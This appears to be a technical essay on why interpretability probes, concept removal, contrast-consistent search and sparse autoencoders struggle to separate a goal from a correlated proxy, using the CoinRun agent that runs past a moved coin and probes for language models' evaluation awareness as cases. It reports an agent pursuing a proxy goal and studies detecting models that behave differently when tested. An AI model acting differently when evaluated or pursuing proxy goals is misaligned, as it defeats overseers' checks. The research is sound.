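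The set of 400 prompts on which these studies scored their probes has the format problem too. The "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Noël also built directions that carried no information about evaluation, by randomly swapping the two sides of the contrast. Their scores were between 70% and 116% of the published ones. As Noël says, these results concern the measurement and don't settle whether the models represent being evaluated.

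*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful contrast, with 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. It argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching does remove exam format as a proxy. But the task texts in Noël's prompts were also identical, and the directions still depended mostly on the wording. Matching removes only the proxies that someone thought to match, and the wording that suggests evaluation or deployment still differs within each pair.

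### When a control has to succeed

Another way to test a suspected proxy is to subtract it from the activations and see whether the probe still works. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, for probes that seem to detect different kinds of reasoning in a language model. They gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B. LogiQA 2.0 stood for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction, which means finding the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe separated the three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

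But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%. To remove format, Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the activations from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted the prediction and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, and chance was 33.3%. They concluded that format accounted for all of the separation.

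This conclusion goes further than the control allows, because the source label is identical to the reasoning label. Regressing activations on the source amounts to subtracting each benchmark's average, apart from a slight shrinkage due to the ridge penalty. After that, all three groups have nearly the same average. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. So accuracy had to fall to about chance, whether the original probe had been detecting question format, vocabulary or a real difference in reasoning.

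Sahoo and colleagues concede in their limitations that including the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave this for future work. Even that control would be hard to interpret if the probe stayed accurate, because the benchmarks also differ in subject and vocabulary. When they restricted the comparison to the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe remained nearly perfect. (They also report that the number of options alone predicts the reasoning type 33.3% of the time. This is puzzling, since it identifies αNLI with certainty, and guessing between the other two should bring the total to about 67%.)

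The paper offers two further pieces of evidence. The model's written reasoning matched descriptions of the intended type only 42.5% of the time. Pushing the activations from one type towards another helped the model correct its mistakes no more reliably than pushing them in random directions. Both tests are weak because the first depends on three short descriptions and the second used at most 15 questions. Together with the identical labels, these results are good reason to doubt that the probe detected reasoning, but they don't show that it detected format instead.

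### Can one remove the wall and keep the coin?

In CoinRun the analogous control would be to remove the wall from the activations and look for the coin in what remains. Using the layer with a = 1 and b = 3, we can see what would happen. The researcher fits a wall probe on the training states and gets weights in the ratio 1 to 3, as before. She then removes that direction from the activations. The first activation used to be c. It becomes

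c − (c + 9w)/10 = 0.9(c − w)

and the second becomes −0.3(c − w). In every training state c = w, so both are zero and nothing is left for a coin probe to find. In other states, the activation that used to encode only the coin now depends equally on the wall. Removing the "wall" has therefore erased the coin where the two coincide and mixed them where they don't.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a more general version of this result in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume that separate activations encode the probed concept and the model's main task, and that the concept's activations are enough to predict it perfectly. Even under these ideal conditions, the probe will also use the main task's activations if they are correlated with the concept in the examples closest to the decision boundary. The proof covers probes that maximize the margin,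 the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Using the correlated activations increases the margin, so the probe uses them even though it could predict the concept perfectly without them. Under mild conditions, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if it runs long enough.

This problem can arise even when the two labels don't coincide everywhere. Suppose a training set included some states with the coin far from the wall, and the activations made those states easy to classify. The coin and the wall could still appear together in the states near the probe's decision boundary, and a coin probe would then give the wall some weight.

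Kumar and colleagues also tested the removal method on classifiers trained to ignore the unwanted concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. In one synthetic task, the classifier looked for number words and the unwanted concept was sentence length. Accuracy fell to chance (50%) over the method's steps, and it fell faster when the two labels were more strongly correlated. In a real task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero.

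Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic task with labels that agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several steps of removal. By then, changing sentence length shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, although it had ignored length at the start. A drop in performance after removing a concept therefore isn't reliable evidence that the network was using it, because these classifiers had not used the concept and their performance still dropped.

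It is also hard to know when removal is complete. If the target and proxy labels agree in a fraction κ of examples, a probe can use the target to predict the proxy's label with accuracy κ, even in a network that has lost every trace of the proxy. In CoinRun, κ = 1, so a probe for the wall would still score 100% on a network with no trace of the wall, as long as the network represented the coin. Lowering that score to chance would require removing the coin as well.

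Removal might be safer where the network keeps the two features in clearly different directions. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) measures this by the cosine between a probe for the task and a probe for the shortcut. Singh fine-tuned two small language models to judge whether film reviews are positive, with a shortcut in up to 99% of the training examples. In one version, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, a speaker number at the start indicated the answer. The two directions overlapped in the capitals version, with cosines of 0.28 and 0.23 for the two models. They were almost perpendicular in the speaker version, although probes could easily detect the speaker number. Penalizing the overlap during training raised accuracy on shortcut-free reviews by 10 points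 in the capitals version and did little in the speaker version.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. In Llama 3.2 1B, the speaker shortcut still produced a gap of about 30 points between reviews with and without it, so the model didn't ignore the shortcut even though the directions were nearly perpendicular. The penalty also improved results by exactly 10.0 points in all four comparisons where Singh reports a benefit (two shortcuts in two models), which is an odd coincidence for experiments with a single random seed.

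Singh's measure also depends on a small set of examples in which shortcut and answer vary independently. If the two always coincided, the two probes would be identical and their cosine would be 1, whatever the network contained. Kumar and colleagues need such examples too. To get a clean probe for comparison, they keep only examples with one value of the main label, among which the concept still varies. In CoinRun, keeping only the training states with the coin in the agent's section would leave only states in the last section, so the probe would have no contrast to fit.

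## What happened when researchers found a coin feature in CoinRun?

In 2020, before anyone had published the experiment with the moved coin, interpretability researchers found a feature in a CoinRun agent that responds to coins. They released the agent's weights and their tools. A year later, the researchers who moved the coin tested the same agent in their altered levels, so we can compare what the feature seemed to show with what the agent did.

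The 2020 team used an algorithm to pick out directions in the activations without labels, then named the directions by looking at pictures. Because they didn't train a probe on labels, the proof about identical labels doesn't apply directly to their method.

### Naming features by eye

The agent had played the original version of the game for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues' agent. It saw one frame at a time and had no memory, so the game drew two small squares in the top left corner of each frame to show the character's velocity. The network had five convolutional layers, then dense ones. Its last layer produced ten numbers, nine for the actor's choice of action and one for the critic. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic's number roughly estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for time.

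The team sampled a few thousand frames and recorded the activations at the third convolutional layer. At each position on a coarse grid over the frame, this layer computes 32 numbers, one per channel. These go into a large table A, with a row for every position in every frame and a column for every channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

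A ≈ W·H

Each row of H is a direction, or mixture of channels, and W gives how strongly each direction is present at each position. Neither H nor W can contain negative numbers, so the directions cannot cancel each other out. In this network, most directions were close to single channels.

To name a direction, the researchers found the positions where it was strongest and looked at the patches of frame around them. When they used 16 directions, their labels included "Coin", "Buzzsaw obstacle" and "Long left-facing wall". They were less sure of other labels, such as "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

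The method could separate coins from walls, even though every training level has both at the end, because the rows of the table are positions rather than whole frames, and a coin and a wall occupy different positions. Data that are perfectly diagonal at the level of game states can therefore contain off-diagonal cases at the level of image patches. These cases help to tell the two objects apart, but not to find out which one the agent is heading for.

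### Which features raise the critic's estimate?

The researchers also wanted to know how each feature affected the critic. Let a be the activations at the chosen layer and F the rest of the network up to the critic's output, so that the estimate is F(a). One could multiply each activation by the gradient of F, which measures how much the output changes if that activation changes slightly. However, the gradient at a single point may be misleading if F is curved. The team used a method called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to a:

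attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The attributions of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0), the change in the critic's estimate when the activations go from zero to a. The researchers described positive attribution as "good news" and negative attribution as "bad news". They then factorized the attributions instead of the activations, because this favours features that both respond to something in the input and affect the output. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative.

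Some features had the wrong sign, though. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. The team's best guess was that credit gets divided wrongly among features that occur together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. One network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimates in training, but if someone moves the coin away from the wall, the first adds 1 point for the coin and the second adds 3.

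As long as the critic simply adds such contributions together, attribution has an advantage over a probe. It depends on the weights after the chosen layer, so it would assign 1 and 1 in the first network and 3 and −1 in the second, and these numbers would still hold after the coin moved. But a real network isn't additive. Let c be 1 if a coin is in view and w be 1 if the end wall is, and suppose the critic computes

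F = max(0, c + w − 1)

Suppose F is 1 if the coin and the wall are both in view and 0 otherwise. At the end of a training level, integrated gradients gives the coin and the wall an attribution of 0.5 each. When the coin appears without the wall, F stays at zero along the whole path, so the coin's attribution is zero. A coin feature can therefore detect coins perfectly and have positive attribution in every training level, yet contribute nothing when the coin is away from the wall.

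### Blinding the agent

The team tested some of its labels by editing the network. To blind the agent to a feature with direction v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along v before the next layer can use it. They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

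| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blinded to buzzsaws | Blinded to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly increased the expected kind of failure. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise in the third row.) This is much better evidence than a label based on pictures, because it shows that the features affect what the agent does. However, the edits only partly blinded the agent. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaws killed the agent in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them. Repeating the edit never produced more than about 50% blindness without damaging the agent's other abilities.

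Both edits concerned hazards. Removing the coin feature would have been informative even in ordinary levels, because it would have removed a sign of the coin inside the network while leaving the wall in view. If the agent had still run to the end, this would have been only a hint that the coin wasn't guiding it, since the network might have had a second way of detecting coins.

### Pictures from outside the training levels

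The "Coin" label was based on frames from ordinary levels, where every coin lies beside the end wall. Gradient-based feature visualization instead starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Because it isn't limited to those frames, it could in principle show whether the feature responds to coins anywhere or only to coins beside walls.

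The technique works well on networks that classify photographs, but with the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first. The researchers tried shifting the image slightly between steps, penalising extreme colours, using other objectives, and even retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork. None of this made a noticeable difference. They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual ability. An agent can recognise objects from a few small configurations of pixels, and such shortcuts work on the narrow range of images in the game but behave unpredictably on others.

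In one incident that fits this explanation, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because of a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network apparently misclassified as a coin. The shape was next to a wall.

The team also noticed that interpretable features were much rarer when the agent had trained on few game levels. They proposed a "diversity hypothesis", according to which varied training data are both necessary and, as a rule, sufficient for a network to develop features that people can interpret. The variety has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features. To test it, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 game levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged whether eight features of each agent were interpretable. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable in the agents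 trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The share of new levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%.

These judgements were noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also intended the claim that varied data are sufficient to describe only a rough tendency, since a feature must also be relevant to the task.

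If the hypothesis is right, it suggests a limit to what anyone could have found in this agent. CoinRun varies the layout of its levels, so we would expect clean features for the objects in them. But the coin is always at the end of the level, so training has no diversity at that more abstract level, and there is no reason to expect separate features for the coin's location and the end of the level.

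### Moving the coin

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Jack Koch) and Langosco (2021) put the published agent into levels with a moved coin. It generally ran past the coin, as their own agents had. So the agent did not go after coins, even though it had a coin detector and its critic's estimate rose when that detector responded.

The critic has to predict reward, and in training a coin in view means that reward is close, whether the actor has learned to seek coins or to run to the right. We should therefore expect a coin feature with positive attribution under either hypothesis, so finding one gives us very little evidence about which is correct.

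jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the feature analysis on frames from the altered levels. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. Where the original analysis had found one clean coin feature, several features now had coins among their strongest examples, some of them mixed with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network seemed to be sensitive to coins in some way that depended on their surroundings, but they couldn't say exactly how.

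They found it more informative to follow the critic's estimate through a single episode. The estimate may have responded to the coin, but it rose much more when the wall at the far right came into view. In the comments, Rohin Shah summarized the post as finding that the actor and the critic both attend much more to the wall than to the coin. That is a lot to conclude from one episode, and another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the researchers had tried several.

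### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton, who had led the 2020 study, replied under the same post. He had no doubt that the agent's behaviour was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he objected to the feature analysis.

Hilton first pointed out that the two teams had used different versions of the game. The published agent was trained on the original version, but the altered levels came from the later one, which lacks the squares in the corner that show velocity. The coin might therefore not be the only cause of the changes. This matters especially for the coin feature, because in the 2020 study it also responded strongly to those squares when the character was running right at full speed. Hilton mentioned that his team had released weights for both versions, so it would have been possible to check.

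jbkjr and Langosco had also used the altered levels twice, to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. With only a few directions to choose, the algorithm will leave out one that has little attribution. The network might still have had exactly the same coin direction as before, with the analysis no longer selecting it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions in ordinary levels and then computing their attributions in the altered ones.

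Hilton noted that even a real drop in the coin's attribution could have two explanations. The coin direction might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or it might respond as before while the later layers make less use of it. In the formula for integrated gradients, the first explanation makes aᵢ smaller and the second makes the integral smaller. Only the second explanation applies to the critic that computes max(0, c + w − 1), because its coin detector works perfectly but its later layers use the detector's output only when there is also a wall. Hilton expected a mixture of the two.

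His last point was that coins can dominate the pictures for a direction in which they have only a small weight, because the method for naming directions shows the most extreme examples. He thought the same had happened in his own study, where a feature labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" had buzzsaws in all its examples but often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. Several features may therefore have coins in their pictures without all being coin features. The objection also somewhat weakens the case for the original label, because the 2020 team chose it from the same kind of pictures.

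Neither author answered in the thread, so the case doesn't show how well the coin feature responded when the coin was moved. A convolutional layer applies the same calculation everywhere in the frame, so it might recognise a coin wherever it lies. But if the convolutions have the usual stride of one pixel, each unit in the third layer depends on a patch 24 pixels wide, in a frame 64 pixels wide. In training, a patch centred on the coin would usually have included part of the end wall, so the feature could have come to respond either to the coin alone or to the coin together with the edge of the wall.

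A coin that the agent has already passed is in the left half of the frame, because the character is always at the centre. No coin appeared there during training, since in ordinary levels the coin is always ahead of the agent. Even if the third layer detected such a coin, the later layers had never been trained to use a coin signal from that side.

To find out, someone could measure the response of the original coin direction in the original version of the game, using frames from all four cells of the grid. The experiment is small, but it requires moving the coin.

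### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning," the paper that moved the coin, also tested the actor and critic of its own agents separately, because the critic doesn't choose actions after training.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggested that agents learn the proxy in CoinRun because the actions it requires are simple (keep moving right). In the 2022 version of the paper, they first compared the critic's estimates with and without a visible coin (n = 950). The critic's estimates were highest for the end wall. They then made the wall permeable to see whether the actor was also aiming for it. Every time the agent reached the wall, it went straight through (n = 114).

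If the actor had been trying to reach the place where the critic's estimate is highest, it should have stayed near the wall. It passed through the wall, which fits "move right" better. The test is weaker evidence about whether the actor was aiming for the end of the level in some looser sense, because training episodes always ended there and the agent never had a reason to learn to stop.

The 2022 version also includes maps of how strongly each pixel influences the critic's estimate. Koch and colleagues made these with ordinary gradients and looked only at the size of the influence, because the signs were hard to interpret, as they had been in 2020. The wall stood out in both ordinary and altered levels, and the coin occasionally did too. From the maps, they concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization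 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Atrey and colleagues for the more general point that such maps are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour, and that researchers have to change something in the game and watch what happens.

Behaviour doesn't quite show how much the coin influences the agent either. *CoinRun* describes a replication in which a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a script that only cycled through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance, but it needn't come from any interest in coins. The trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer than the script and passes more places where a coin might be.

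## Can methods that use no labels avoid the problem?

The proof that a probe can't tell the coin from the end of the level depends on both goals giving the same labels. A method that uses no labels might avoid this problem by looking for a direction in the activations with some property that the intended concept has and its proxies lack. Researchers have tried this most seriously with truth, because they want to know what a language model represents as true even where nobody can label the answers.

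### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a clear-cut question can't have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer. A direction that represents truth should respect this, and Burns, Ye and colleagues expected few other features to do so. CCS first turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but the method doesn't use a label for which one.

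The language model processes both texts, x⁺ (with "Yes") and x⁻ (with "No"), and the researcher records the activations. The two texts differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the word, she subtracts the average activations of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. She then fits a linear probe p, which gives each text a probability of being true, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

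[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output one half would also make this loss zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The probe's answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

Burns and colleagues tried this on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompts, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed as accurate as before. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the probe found truth because of consistency.

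### Every yes-or-no feature is consistent

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can minimize both losses without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that gives each question a 0 or a 1, such as 1 if it has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

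Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem applies to any probe, including an imperfect one. To reverse the probe's answer to one question, we replace p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with 1 − p(x⁻) for that question only. The quantity squared in the consistency loss changes sign, so this loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same, provided it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. (The original version favours those near 0, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected.) By reversing the right set of answers, we can therefore turn any probe into any classifier without changing its loss.

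Removing the labels makes the problem worse in this respect, because coin labels at least rule out every function that gets some training state wrong, while the CCS loss rules out no yes-or-no feature.

The theorems concern what exists among all possible functions, but a linear probe on real activations can't express most of those functions, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Which function CCS finds depends on its inductive bias, so it might still find the one that tracks truth.

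### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Each contrast pair described the same review once as positive and once as negative. In the modified prompts, they added "Banana" after a randomly chosen half of the examples and "Shed" after the other half. They fitted 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

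With ordinary prompts, the probes mostly identified the sentiment of the review. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". Two simpler methods without labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also picked up the added word. Logistic regression with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

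For a more realistic distraction, the researchers inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The methods without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similar effect.

"Banana" doesn't fully cancel out, even though it appears in both texts of a pair. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If the model also represents combinations of features, switching from "positive" to "negative" shifts the activations slightly differently when the last word is "Banana" than when it is "Shed". Subtracting the overall averages leaves half of this difference in every pair, with one sign for "Banana" and the opposite sign for "Shed". CCS can use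 this remainder like any other feature that flips between the two texts.

Their remedy is to sort the pairs into clusters of similar activations and subtract averages within each cluster. On Mistral-7B, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with the random words, and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's opinion. Alice's opinion had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had found, and only a few of the probes on this model followed it.

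In all these experiments, the word and the opinion were random, so they disagreed with the review about half the time. If every positive review had instead ended in "Banana" and every negative one in "Shed", the clusters would have separated positive reviews from negative ones. In the "Banana" cluster, the text with the answer "positive" would always have been the true one, and subtracting the average of those texts would have removed truth along with the word. The remedy therefore needs off-diagonal examples, though they don't have to be labelled.

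Real activations don't follow this reasoning exactly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that CCS did much worse when fitted to only correct solutions to mathematical problems than when fitted to a balanced set of correct and incorrect ones. When fitted to only incorrect solutions, it did as well as with the balanced set or better. They call this surprising, since subtracting averages should remove the truth signal in both cases.

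They also tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. One dataset consists of public statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about correctness. In mathematical problems, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points when a character agreed with one of the solutions, but by less than 2 when the grammatical tense changed. The more prominent distraction lowered accuracy more, which fits the pattern for probes trained with labels.

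Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced this preference to the confidence loss. If the probe's weights have a fixed length, training can increase its confidence only by turning it towards directions in which the activations vary more. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes fitted with the confidence loss alone had average accuracies of 81% to 100%, compared with 60% to 70% for probes fitted with the consistency loss alone. Consistency, the property that was supposed to distinguish truth, therefore contributes rather little to CCS's accuracy.

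CoinRun poses a more basic obstacle because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes, even CCS needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. The CoinRun agent doesn't read sentences, so a contrast pair for the coin would have to be two pictures of the same moment, one with the coin and one without. At the end of a level, the picture without the coin would still show the wall, which is an off-diagonal state. If the researcher removed the wall as well, the coin and the wall would appear and disappear together in every pair, and CCS couldn't separate them.

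### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Other methods use no contrast pairs and try to split the activations into separate features. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. In the earlier example, the layer's two activations are c for the coin and 3w for the wall. Every training state lies at (1, 3) or (−1, −3), so the first component is the line through these two points, and no variation is left for a second. A state's position along this line is proportional to c + 9w, so the component follows the wall when c and w differ, as the probe trained with labels did.

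Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems with a 2019 finding by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised methods seemingly can't identify disentangled representations, in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor. For example, let x and y be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent, with the same distribution, so even unlimited unlabelled data can't show whether the underlying factors are x and y or these two mixtures. Here x and y vary freely, so the difficulty exists even when all four cells of the grid contain data.

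An additional assumption can resolve it. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few of many possible features are present at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns the activations into a long list of numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the activations by multiplying each latent by its own direction and adding the results. It is trained to minimize reconstruction error while keeping most latents at zero, often by penalizing their total size.

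An autoencoder can separate features that often occur together, as long as they sometimes occur apart. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from two perpendicular features. The second feature was present 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it wasn't. An autoencoder with a latent for each feature recovered both. An autoencoder with only one latent and a weak penalty mixed some of the second feature into the first, because representing both imperfectly gave a smaller error than representing one perfectly. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and they also found it in autoencoders trained on a language model, where it was much worse with few latents but still present with 65,536.

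In CoinRun's training states, the coin and the wall appear either together or not at all, so sparsity favours merging them into one latent. Suppose the coin adds a vector d₁ of length 1 to the activations and the wall adds a perpendicular vector d₂ of length 3. An autoencoder with separate latents for coin and wall needs values of 1 and 3, so its penalty is proportional to their sum, 4. With a single latent for d₁ + d₂, the value is √(1 + 9), or about 3.16. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty favours the merged latent however many latents are available. Limiting the number of active latents also favours merging, since the merged version uses one latent instead of two.

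If the merged latent measures how far the activations extend along d₁ + d₂, its value would be about 2.85 for a wall alone and 0.32 for a coin alone. These figures are predictions for an idealized layer. A real autoencoder might still partly separate the coin from the wall if their activations varied in strength from frame to frame.

Theorems about when label-free methods recover the true features rely on conditions that don't hold when the goal and proxy always coincide. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that different features rarely occur together, and it identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. For CoinRun's training states, that set contains one feature for the coin and wall together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that researchers have a poor understanding of whether ordinary sparse autoencoders meet the conditions for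 a unique decomposition.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a proposed improvement that fine-tunes a language model together with its autoencoder and pushes the directions to be perpendicular. This makes the decomposition closer to unique when features overlap in direction. It wouldn't separate coin from wall, because infinitely many pairs of perpendicular vectors add up to the same d₁ + d₂.

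*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) claims to identify an unwanted factor without labels, but its method still relies on decorrelated data from earlier training. It considers language models whose fine-tuning data tie an unwanted factor to the task, and it assumes that the two were independent in the much broader data on which the model first trained. Under that assumption, the new link is statistically unexpected given the earlier data, and it produces an unusually large gradient for the unwanted factor. An agent that learned CoinRun from scratch has no such earlier training.

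### Finding a direction and naming it

Suppose that some method did return two clean directions, u for the coin and v for the wall. Somebody still has to work out which is which. On the training states, u and v are strong in the same frames and correlate equally well with any label, so nothing in those states would count against swapping the names. A frame with a coin and no wall would settle the matter, since only u would respond to it. Such a frame is an off-diagonal example, even if someone draws it by hand. (The 2020 team avoided this problem by naming its coin feature from image patches instead of whole frames.)

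CCS has a small version of this problem. Under the corrected version, a probe p and its opposite, 1 − p, have the same loss, so CCS divides the questions into two groups without showing which group's answer is "Yes". Burns and colleagues report the more accurate of the two readings, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose that, in principle, needs none. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, fits CCS without labels, then uses labels to choose between p and 1 − p.

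Even a seemingly obvious description of what a probe detects can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probe for Alice's opinion may have nothing to do with Alice. Each prompt contains her verdict and ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probe could be detecting whether the final word matches the one in Alice's verdict, which would give the same answers on every prompt in the experiment. Prompts in which Alice expresses her view in other words might distinguish the two explanations.

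The intended target may also lack any structure that a method could use to pick it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a different method, which looks for labels that are consistent and easy for a language model to predict from one another. To show its limits, the researchers made pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. The preference was the researchers' own, and the language model had no reason to connect the sun with a poem's quality.

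### More than one candidate

The strongest argument for these methods is that they can propose candidates and show when there are several. Schouten and Bloem developed a variant of CCS that does this well. It adds the activations of the two texts in each pair. A feature that flips between the texts cancels out in the sum, but a feature they share doesn't. For every direction, the method then compares the variance of these sums with the variance of the individual activations. This is an eigenvalue problem whose solution ranks the directions by how reliably they flip. If one eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature, and if two stand out, there are probably two.

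Schouten and Bloem applied this to COPA, a dataset in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS did little better than chance, and two eigenvalues stood out. They read the most extreme examples along the top direction and found that it sorted the answers by sentiment, with "His guests went hungry" on one side and "His guests were gracious" on the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes.

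A researcher with only the CCS result might have concluded that the model didn't represent the answers. But the eigenvalues pointed to two features, and reading some examples was enough to name one of them. This worked because the pleasant answers in COPA are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the right answer had always been the pleasant one, the two features would have flipped together and could have produced a single large eigenvalue. So finding only one large eigenvalue is poor evidence that there is only one candidate, even though finding a second is good evidence of another.

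The usefulness of a list of candidates depends partly on its length. Burns suggested that a model has only a few features that behave like truth, so one could list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 candidate directions, which made the results more robust to some distractions, but not reliably.

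If the list contains the right direction, a researcher can look for examples where the candidates disagree and ask a person about them. Methods that train several classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data use the same idea. On CoinRun's training states, a coin direction and a wall direction never disagree, so the researcher would have no examples to ask about.

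## Can the missing labels be borrowed from other tasks or from language?

Every coin in CoinRun's training levels has a wall nearby, but coins appear without walls in many other settings. So the researcher could fit a coin probe on the network's activations in another task, where coins and level ends vary independently, and then apply it in CoinRun.

### What has to carry over

This works only if the direction that stands for the coin in the other task also stands for the coin in CoinRun. Suppose that in the other task an activation u is +1 when there is a coin and −1 when there isn't, so that the probe only has to read u. In CoinRun the same activation might be

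u = (1 − s)·c + s·w

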